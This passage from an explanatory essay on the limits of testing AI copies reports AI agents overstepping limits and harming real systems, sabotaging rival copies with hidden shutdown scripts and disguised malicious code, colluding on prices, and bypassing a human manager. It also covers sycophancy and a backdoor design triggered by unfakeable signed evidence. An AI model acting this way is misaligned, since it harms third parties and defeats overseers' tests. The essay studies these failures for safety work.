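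Anthropic also replayed the session with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

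Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company, but the company had almost the same name as its fictional target, and it assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. In replays, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate of action against it from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the setting looked would have missed the model's mistaken belief that it had permission.

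The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work, and it ended up inside a stranger's system. The research model that lost its target had no command for abandoning the task. When Anthropic replayed the research model's session and offered a way to give up without penalty, the model took it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone.

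In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed. In September, it judged that they had shown biased reasoning, by reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It calls the incidents serious and worse than anything in its earlier system cards, but not a new kind of misalignment. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing the incidents.

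Anthropic had no warning from tests before release, none of which had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution. It then built such a test and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably inflated, since the automated auditor that ran the scenario was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

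These incidents are also hard to interpret. In every harmful run, the model said it believed something about the situation was fake, and it was right. The misconduct therefore also occurs in a simulation, and only the harm requires the real world. Before these incidents, a tester who saw a model attack an imitation of PyPI might reasonably have excused it because nobody could be hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests and saw Mythos 5 overstep its task in nine of 43 runs. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the test.

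Anthropic did not find a definite cause. It suspects that training in simulated environments may make models more likely to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the website or program was only a mock-up, which was true at the time. Anthropic also now thinks it was a mistake to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that rewarded models for accepting that a task was impossible.

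### Evidence that a tester cannot fake

Testers can fake most of the clues that current models respond to. One typed sentence from peralice changed Fable 5.2's behaviour, and one line of output invented by Anthropic stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The hardest mind to test would be one that behaves perfectly until it sees evidence that no tester can produce.

A mind that waits for a certain date before misbehaving would be easy to catch, because the tester can change the clock. If the mind waits for a future event instead, the tester can fake the event. No tester in December 2026 knows who will win an election in 2028, but an isolated mind doesn't know either, so the tester can pick a winner and write newspapers that report the result. The mind might notice inconsistencies, but it has nothing to compare the newspapers with, so it could never be sure that it had seen the real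 result.

To be certain, the mind needs evidence that is easy to check but practically impossible to produce early. Suppose an observatory publishes a measurement every day with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The mind learned the public key during training. It behaves well until it sees a correctly signed measurement from 2028 or later, then does whatever it had been holding back.

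A canary started in December 2026 and run at 1,000 times normal speed would pass the beginning of 2028 on its own clock within about ten hours. But the observatory would not yet have made the measurement, so the canary would not be exposed to this trigger, however fast it ran.

Unless the observatory helps, the tester can only try to forge the signature. With a typical modern scheme, this takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years, and one 1,000 times faster would still need about ten billion.

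Connecting the canary to the outside world would not help much either, because it would see the signed measurement at the same moment as every other connected copy and so give no advance warning. A million copies could change their behaviour on the same day, much as the 787's four generator units would all have shut down together.

Ordinary rewards could not have directly shaped such a mind's response to the trigger, because the trigger can't occur in training. Somebody would have to plant the behaviour, or the mind would have to arrive at it by planning ahead. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, by Ding, Yang and colleagues, describes a related kind of planted behaviour, which stays hidden and starts some time after its trigger appears. The models in Anthropic's incidents showed no sign of waiting like this, and instead acted openly and went straight for their immediate task.

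Testers also control the mind's hardware, an advantage the thought experiment hides. They don't have to forge the signature if they can make the mind conclude that a fake one is valid. A mind that uses a separate program to check signatures is easy to deceive, because the tester can replace the program. If the mind does the calculation itself, the tester could try to alter its internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing internal signals of test awareness. But to do this for the observatory's signature, testers would first have to find an internal state that has never yet occurred. Unfakeable evidence defeats any test that works through what the mind sees and hears, but it may not defeat one that examines the mind's internal activity, if testers know what to look for.

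### Would a better simulation be enough?

Testers can fix a simulation's omissions by building a better one, once they know what is missing. After the researchers learned about Ash's mailbox, they could have built an imitation with a second copy on a server. Anthropic has added impossible security exercises to its standard tests and is extending them to runs of thousands of turns, and developers can also replay data from real use. Each addition closes a gap permanently. But Anthropic added these exercises after its models had broken into real systems, and it says that other gaps probably remain.

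Delayed consequences are harder to simulate, because a simulation can skip the wait only by supplying the consequence itself, and its builder has to know what that would be. Sometimes this is easy. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, the agent left two programs running with no instruction to stop. A tester who owned the machine could speed it up and watch the waste build up, because all the relevant effects occur inside the machine. A 24-hour timer is just as easy to imitate, if someone remembers that it exists. But a tester would be much less likely to script a stranger's agent accusing Ash of theft two days later. Better simulation helps with the delays that testers already understand, but they have to wait to discover other delayed consequences.

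More realistic tests partly help when a mind's behavior depends on whether it believes it is being tested. If it could not distinguish the test from deployment, its conduct in one would be a fair guide to its conduct in the other. But realistic tests also give the mind less reason to believe that the real world is real. Suppose 99% of the situations it has known were simulated, so that the odds of a new one being real start at 1 to 99. If it then sees evidence that is 20 times likelier in reality than in a simulation, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If better simulations make the same evidence only twice as likely in reality, the probability is about 2%. Such a mind would behave well almost everywhere if it behaves well whenever it suspects a test. If it instead thinks simulated harm doesn't matter, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, it would be dangerous almost everywhere,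 although testers would at least see the danger.

The simulation also has to fool more than the average copy. Among a million deployed copies, some will meet far stranger and more convincing evidence that their situation is real than one canary does, and any of them might act on it. A simulation good enough for nearly every situation would still miss those cases, along with any trigger like the observatory's signature.

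The alternative is to make the mind's conduct independent of what it believes about the setting, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for this and advises the model to act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. Testers can partly check for it by changing what the model believes and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In Anthropic's simulation of the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 decided less often than Mythos 5 that the setting was fake, and when they did, they were less likely to do severe harm. The second result is more reassuring because it doesn't depend on the simulation having fooled them.

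## Failures that need people's reactions

A copy can behave acceptably in every scripted test and still cause harm through the way people respond to it. For instance, they may reward it for flattering them, or stop practising a skill because it does the work for them.

People's reactions can cause harm through two feedback loops. In the first, people change how the AI behaves, either because the developer trains it on their approval or because their messages steer a conversation. In the second, the AI influences people, who then use it differently even though the model is unchanged.

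### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, the term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder, ChatGPT wrote affirmations praising hunger.

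OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training had changed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

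Changes that each look harmless can add up to this. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. In this example, with invented numbers, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval carries 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 7.2 to 5.8. Raising the weight to 30% narrows that lead to 6.8 to 6.2, and raising it again to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 6.6 to 6.4.

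The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Given these results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease.

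OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, published that week, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, on May 2, it called the launch the wrong decision and said the A/B test had lacked the right signals. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

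OpenAI had connected a canary to real people, and this did not solve the problem. The test group presumably received the same flattery as everyone else, but the test measured approval, so flattery counted as success. The exposure formula gives the probability that a failure occurs during a test, which is higher than the probability that anyone recognises it. User ratings had also helped to train the model, so the test missed the same fault as the training. A larger test with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

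The episode is weaker evidence that such failures take a long time to appear, because OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release. People's reactions helped to create the fault during training, but a test without them could have revealed it afterwards. If a script had shown an isolated canary a hundred bad business plans, the canary would have praised them within minutes.

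### Long conversations

People can also change a copy's behaviour without any training, because the model computes each answer from what both sides have already written. If the model goes along with a strange or dangerous idea, the person may go further in the next message, and the model then has to continue a conversation in which that idea is already normal.

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI as saying that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. The article concerns a lawsuit over the death of a teenager, Adam. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. One case can't establish how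 common such conversations are, but a test limited to opening messages would miss the weakening that OpenAI describes.

Delusions can grow through a similar exchange. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that radio broadcasts contain messages meant for him. Each time he tells a chatbot this, it agrees, and he treats its answer as slight evidence, 1.1 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. After five answers, his confidence is only 15%. After 50, the odds have grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and he is 93% sure. His mistake is to count the answers as independent evidence when the chatbot is only repeating what he told it. A five-message test would show the small initial rise in his confidence but give little indication of how large it would become.

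In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates that look for signs of risk emerging over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that, in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These gains are substantial, but the share of responses that are still unsafe depends on the starting rate. If the 52% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 50% to 76%, or from 64% to 97%.

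Long conversations are difficult to test even when developers have many recorded ones. If they replay an old conversation to a new model, the person's tenth message still responds to the old model's ninth reply rather than the new model's. Developers can instead have another AI play the person, but this works only if it reacts as a real person would.

### Doctors who use AI for some patients

The second loop can cause harm even when the AI works as intended. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres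 that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was switched on.

The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

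The doctors may have come to rely on the tool and paid less attention without it, but the study cannot establish this, partly because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The busier doctors might have hurried, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients in the two periods probably differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

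Another result from the study also makes it less convincing that the doctors simply lost unaided skill. With the tool switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the tool was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have lost more skill than the tool could replace, or the change in patients or workload may have reduced detection both with and without the tool. The difference between the two rates was also small enough to be due to chance.

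If AI did cause the decline, it would undermine the comparison that canarying depends on. A hospital that compared AI days with other days after the introduction would credit the tool with a gain of about 3 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though detection on AI days was about 3 points lower than before the introduction. Statisticians call it interference when treating some patients affects the outcomes of others, which would happen here because the same doctors examine patients with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI for this reason. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's control group had been using AI.

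A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma:

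| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors had a statistically significant gain with AI, and after it was removed, their adjusted rate was almost the same as before they had used it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, so any loss may fade once the tool is gone. In Pedersen and colleagues' own study, however, three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, and ordinary learning over many months could have hidden some loss. The experienced doctors also did not gain significantly from the tool, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

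The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are. This seems true of colonoscopy. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

### Experiments on skill and dependence

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from changes in patients or workload, although their tasks are more artificial. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group use an assistant based on GPT-5. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. But the screening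 meant to exclude people who couldn't do fractions was easier to pass with AI help, so the AI group may have included weaker participants.

The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group solved 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could have been chance. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Since participants chose how to use the assistant, this doesn't prove that hints are safer. Participants were also paid the same whether or not they solved anything, so the AI group's lower score may partly reflect reluctance to make an effort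 after losing the assistant.

Other experiments found similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better at mathematics practice but worse at later unaided work than students who had never had it. A version designed to guide students largely prevented the harm. The same paper reports Shen and Tamkin's finding that people given AI learned an unfamiliar programming library less well. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may have asked more often.

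Ordinary measures of success can miss such a decline. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real or fake in sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI and judged them again, then judged new items without it. Discussing items with the AI raised accuracy on them by 22 points in the first session and 26 in the last. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

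A developer who measured only how much the AI raised accuracy within each session would have thought it was becoming more useful. But every participant used the AI, so there was no control group to rule out boredom or harder items. Accuracy at the start of each session, before the AI appeared, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could have been chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the larger drop and that people partly recovered between sessions.

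Lost skill matters most when people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI makes an error in 1% of its tasks and its users catch 80% of those errors, so 2 errors get through in every 1,000 tasks. If users grow less attentive and catch only half, 5 get through. Tests of the AI alone would show no change, however many copies the developer tested, because the AI still makes errors at the same rate.

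### Retraining on people the system has changed

The two loops join when a system changes people's behaviour and the developer then trains the next version on that new behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that can change what they are predicting. For example, a traffic app that forecasts a clear road may send enough drivers there to block it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that when developers deploy a machine-learning model fitted to current data, the deployment shifts the data on which people will judge the model.

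Repeated retraining can then drift a long way, although each round looks sound. Suppose users always prefer a chatbot 5% more agreeable than the one they are used to, and the developer trains each new version to match:

- **Round 1:** Users accustomed to an agreeableness of 10.0 prefer 10.5, so the developer moves it to 10.5.
- **Round 20:** Users accustomed to 25.3 prefer 26.5, so the developer moves it to 26.5.

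Every new version of the chatbot fits its users' preferences exactly and would beat the previous version in an A/B test. But after 20 rounds, the chatbot is more than two and a half times as agreeable as it was at the start, and no test has compared the last version with the first.

Repeated retraining doesn't always increase a model's agreeableness without limit. Suppose people used to a level of agreeableness *a* prefer a level of *c* + *ka*, where *c* is a fixed part of their taste and *k* measures how strongly habit shifts it. If each round of retraining matches the model to that preference and *k* is between 0 and 1, the changes shrink and agreeableness settles at *c*/(1 − *k*). The model then fits the preferences it has produced, a condition called performative stability. New data give the developer no reason to change the model, even though it may still be far too agreeable for its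 users' good.

A developer cannot tell from the first round whether the loop will settle. In the example above, *c* = 0 and *k* = 1.05. With *c* = 5.5 and *k* = 0.5, users accustomed to a level of 10 would also prefer 10.5, but the model would eventually settle at 11. To tell the two cases apart, the developer must deploy at least two levels of agreeableness and give people time to get used to each.

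The people in a test may also react differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictions that affect both a sample, such as an app's existing users, and the wider population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate until it is used on people outside the sample. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world with a model and learning from it. OpenAI's A/B test resembles the worst case because a small group liked a model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. But OpenAI's accounts of the test don't establish that the group's tastes were unusual, and poor measurement is enough to explain the result.

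*Dissecting Performative Prediction* treats adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to get a different result, as a form of performative prediction. Once a bank deploys a model to detect fraud, for example, fraudsters have a reason to learn what it misses. The bank can't learn from past fraud how fraudsters will adapt to the model, because that fraud happened before the model existed.

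### Waiting for messages and habits

Running a canary faster does little to speed up its conversation with a person. Suppose the person takes 60 seconds to read each answer and write the next message, and the copy normally takes 10 seconds to reply. A conversation of 300 exchanges lasts five hours and 50 minutes. At 1,000 times normal speed, the copy replies in a hundredth of a second, but the conversation still lasts about five hours, an overall speed-up of 1.17 times.

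Habits take even longer to form, and measuring them requires many observations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% at the usual significance level, researchers need about 820 unaided examinations before hospitals introduce the AI and another 820 after. The Polish centres performed about seven a day in the later period, so the second group alone would take nearly four months. Adding hospitals would provide the examinations sooner, but doctors would still need months of using the AI to form the habit.

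Some reactions appear quickly. Liu and colleagues found that people performed worse unaided after only 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, so a developer could have detected this effect in a one-day trial with several hundred people. Such a trial can't show whether the effect grows with daily use, as Liu and colleagues fear, or fades after people stop, as the Norwegian results suggest it might.

Developers may also replace a model before anyone can observe its longer-term effects. By the time of the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, or about one every ten weeks. Any one version would probably have been replaced before a three-month study of its effect on people's habits could finish.

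## Failures that need other agents

Two agents can each pass every test alone and still fail when they meet. Hammond, Chan and colleagues showed this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) with two versions of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it. When the two versions shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas models without this training failed in only 2.

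A tester who examined either version alone would have found nothing wrong. Failures of this kind need only a few peers. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes several that start among two to five agents. For instance, each agent may withhold the confidential part of a record, but their combined answers may be enough to reconstruct it.

### Why safety does not compose

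A property composes if a group has it whenever every member has it. Being unable to lift a piano doesn't compose, because four people who each fail alone may manage it together. Safety often doesn't compose either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe.

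Refusing harmful requests is one property that each agent can have and a group of them can lack. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for cyber espionage. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hackers had Claude divide the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Each of those agents could have passed a test of whether it refuses to attack a company, because its own task didn't look like part of an attack.

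Corrigibility is a less obvious example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) traces the term to Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 applied it to agents that tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off. They also wanted such agents to avoid deception and to preserve and repair safety measures. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) define corrigibility more narrowly: an agent is corrigible if it expects waiting for a human's approval to turn out at least as well as acting at once or switching itself off. They prove that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group.

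Their proof builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a single agent that doesn't know whether its action would help or harm. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a human who knows the truth will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

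That reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the human chooses an option of value *v* with a probability proportional to exp(*v*/β), so that a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is confident enough in its own estimate that the human's advice isn't worth the risk of a mistake.

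### Two agents that will not wait

Agrawal and colleagues then imagine a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. An agent can launch its campaign, scrap it or wait for the marketing manager to decide. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but makes mistakes, with β = 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the firm earns 0.4 times the first campaign's profit plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 1.

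Both agents are corrigible alone. If the other agent scraps its campaign, waiting is worth 0.49 and launching only 0.48. The full table gives the profit that each agent expects for the firm, with agent 1's estimate first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
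| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 does better by launching than by waiting, whatever agent 2 does. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching, with a payoff of 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both launching is therefore the only pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite choices that neither agent would gain by changing alone. Both agents bypass the manager, and each expects less profit than if both had waited.

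Each agent is trying to prevent a particular mistake. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. By launching, agent 1 forces the firm to run at least part of agent 1's campaign.

The threshold for a single agent explains why the second agent matters so much. Once agent 2 has launched, agent 1's decision changes the firm's profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' profits. Agent 1 expects this change to be worth 0.38, slightly less than the 0.48 it expected alone. But the variance has fallen from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 is now much surer of its decision's effect, so it no longer wants the manager's opinion. The result also holds for agents that pass the individual test by a wider margin. By the same calculation, launching together is an equilibrium whenever each agent expects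 its own campaign to earn between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other's to lose as much.

Agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together if the profit from running both campaigns is exactly the sum of their separate profits. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever this agent does, so it doesn't affect this agent's choice. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, but a small departure from the sum can break corrigibility. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action is corrigible alone, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55 and it stops waiting.

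The result is a theorem about a simplified world, and it gives no estimate of how often real agents would behave this way. It holds only if the manager makes mistakes, because waiting would never be worse if the manager were perfect. The agents also choose simultaneously and can't talk. Each knows that the other has the opposite opinion of the two campaigns but gives that opinion no weight, though a sensible colleague would usually give it some. Real agents might compare estimates and agree to wait, or they might mislead each other.

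An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example with two nations' cyber-defence systems. Each prefers to wait for approval if it expects the other to wait, and to act if it expects the other to act. It is stable for both to wait or for both to act, so a tester who examined one system alone couldn't tell which would happen.

### Facts in separate hands

Hammond and colleagues sort failures between agents by what the agents want and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

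- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together, as the two driving models did.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they ought to compete or check one another.

They expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion might get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the goals that bring them into conflict or lead them to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on all three.

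The miscoordination experiment used what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four interviewers are choosing between two candidates. All four know the same three points for Ann, and each knows a different point for Bob. Each interviewer alone has more reason to choose Ann, but together they know four points for Bob and only three for Ann. They will correctly choose Bob only if they each mention the point the others don't know and believe what the others tell them.

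Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this sort about hiring, investment and buying property. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The weaker groups did worse than chance because the facts shared by all the agents pointed to the wrong answer, and discussion reinforced the effect of those facts.

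A developer who tested one agent with the complete file would therefore have concluded that the model was excellent at such decisions. Mythos 5's score supports the prediction that better models will coordinate better, although groups of its agents still got about one choice in seven wrong.

Ordinary office work can go wrong in a similar way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. They give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request accurately but leaves out the departure city and the class of ticket. A booking agent that usually serves executives fills in the missing details as it would for them and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. Reid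 and colleagues recommend a form with required fields, so that the booking agent notices missing details and asks for them.

### A fight over one server

In its conflict experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model a machine each and told them to rewrite a Python program running on a fourth machine. It assigned each copy a different programming language and didn't tell any of them about the others. Each model went through 120 episodes of four hours each. A single copy given any one of these instructions would have had an ordinary programming job, with no other agent to conflict with.

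Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Copies disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's. One copy of Claude Opus 4.8 planned to give one of these shutdown scripts a harmless name so that the others wouldn't find it.

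The models differed more in how they stopped. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, usually because one copy locked the others out, or were still going at the four-hour limit. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three copies accepted. In many successful episodes, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

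Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98% suggests, because in some episodes one of its copies won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. On a real company's server, the damage done before the truce would matter. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action faster.

Some truces were also questionable. In several episodes, Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version ran best. In one, the copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result gracefully, but in doing so they abandoned their own users' instructions to honour a deal the agents made among themselves.

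The sabotage is a failure, even if the unfinished work isn't. Anthropic gave the three copies contradictory orders, so at least two of them could not succeed, and employees with such orders would also get in one another's way. But most employees would ask their manager before disabling a colleague's account.

### Matching prices in public

Anthropic tested collusion by having three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand pricing game, where customers buy from the cheapest seller. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. Competition in such a game should push prices down almost to cost.

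Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board where they all listed what they charged.

A public board can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose four sellers pay 10 for each item and share 100 customers equally. At a price of 20, each earns 250 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 takes every customer and earns 900 for one round, but once the others match the cut, all four earn 225. Since the others will see any cut on the board, a seller that expects them to match it may keep its price at 20.

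The explicit agreements in the private channel are stronger evidence of collusion than the equal prices, since fierce competition also brings sellers to the same price, close to cost. Hammond and colleagues describe evidence from real markets, in an investigation of German petrol stations. Many stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and in local markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins by 28%.

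The agents in the pricing game colluded while following their instructions to make money, and none needed a hidden goal to do so. Collusion takes at least two sellers, so a tester could give a lone agent a thousand pricing problems and never see it.

### Why copies are a special case

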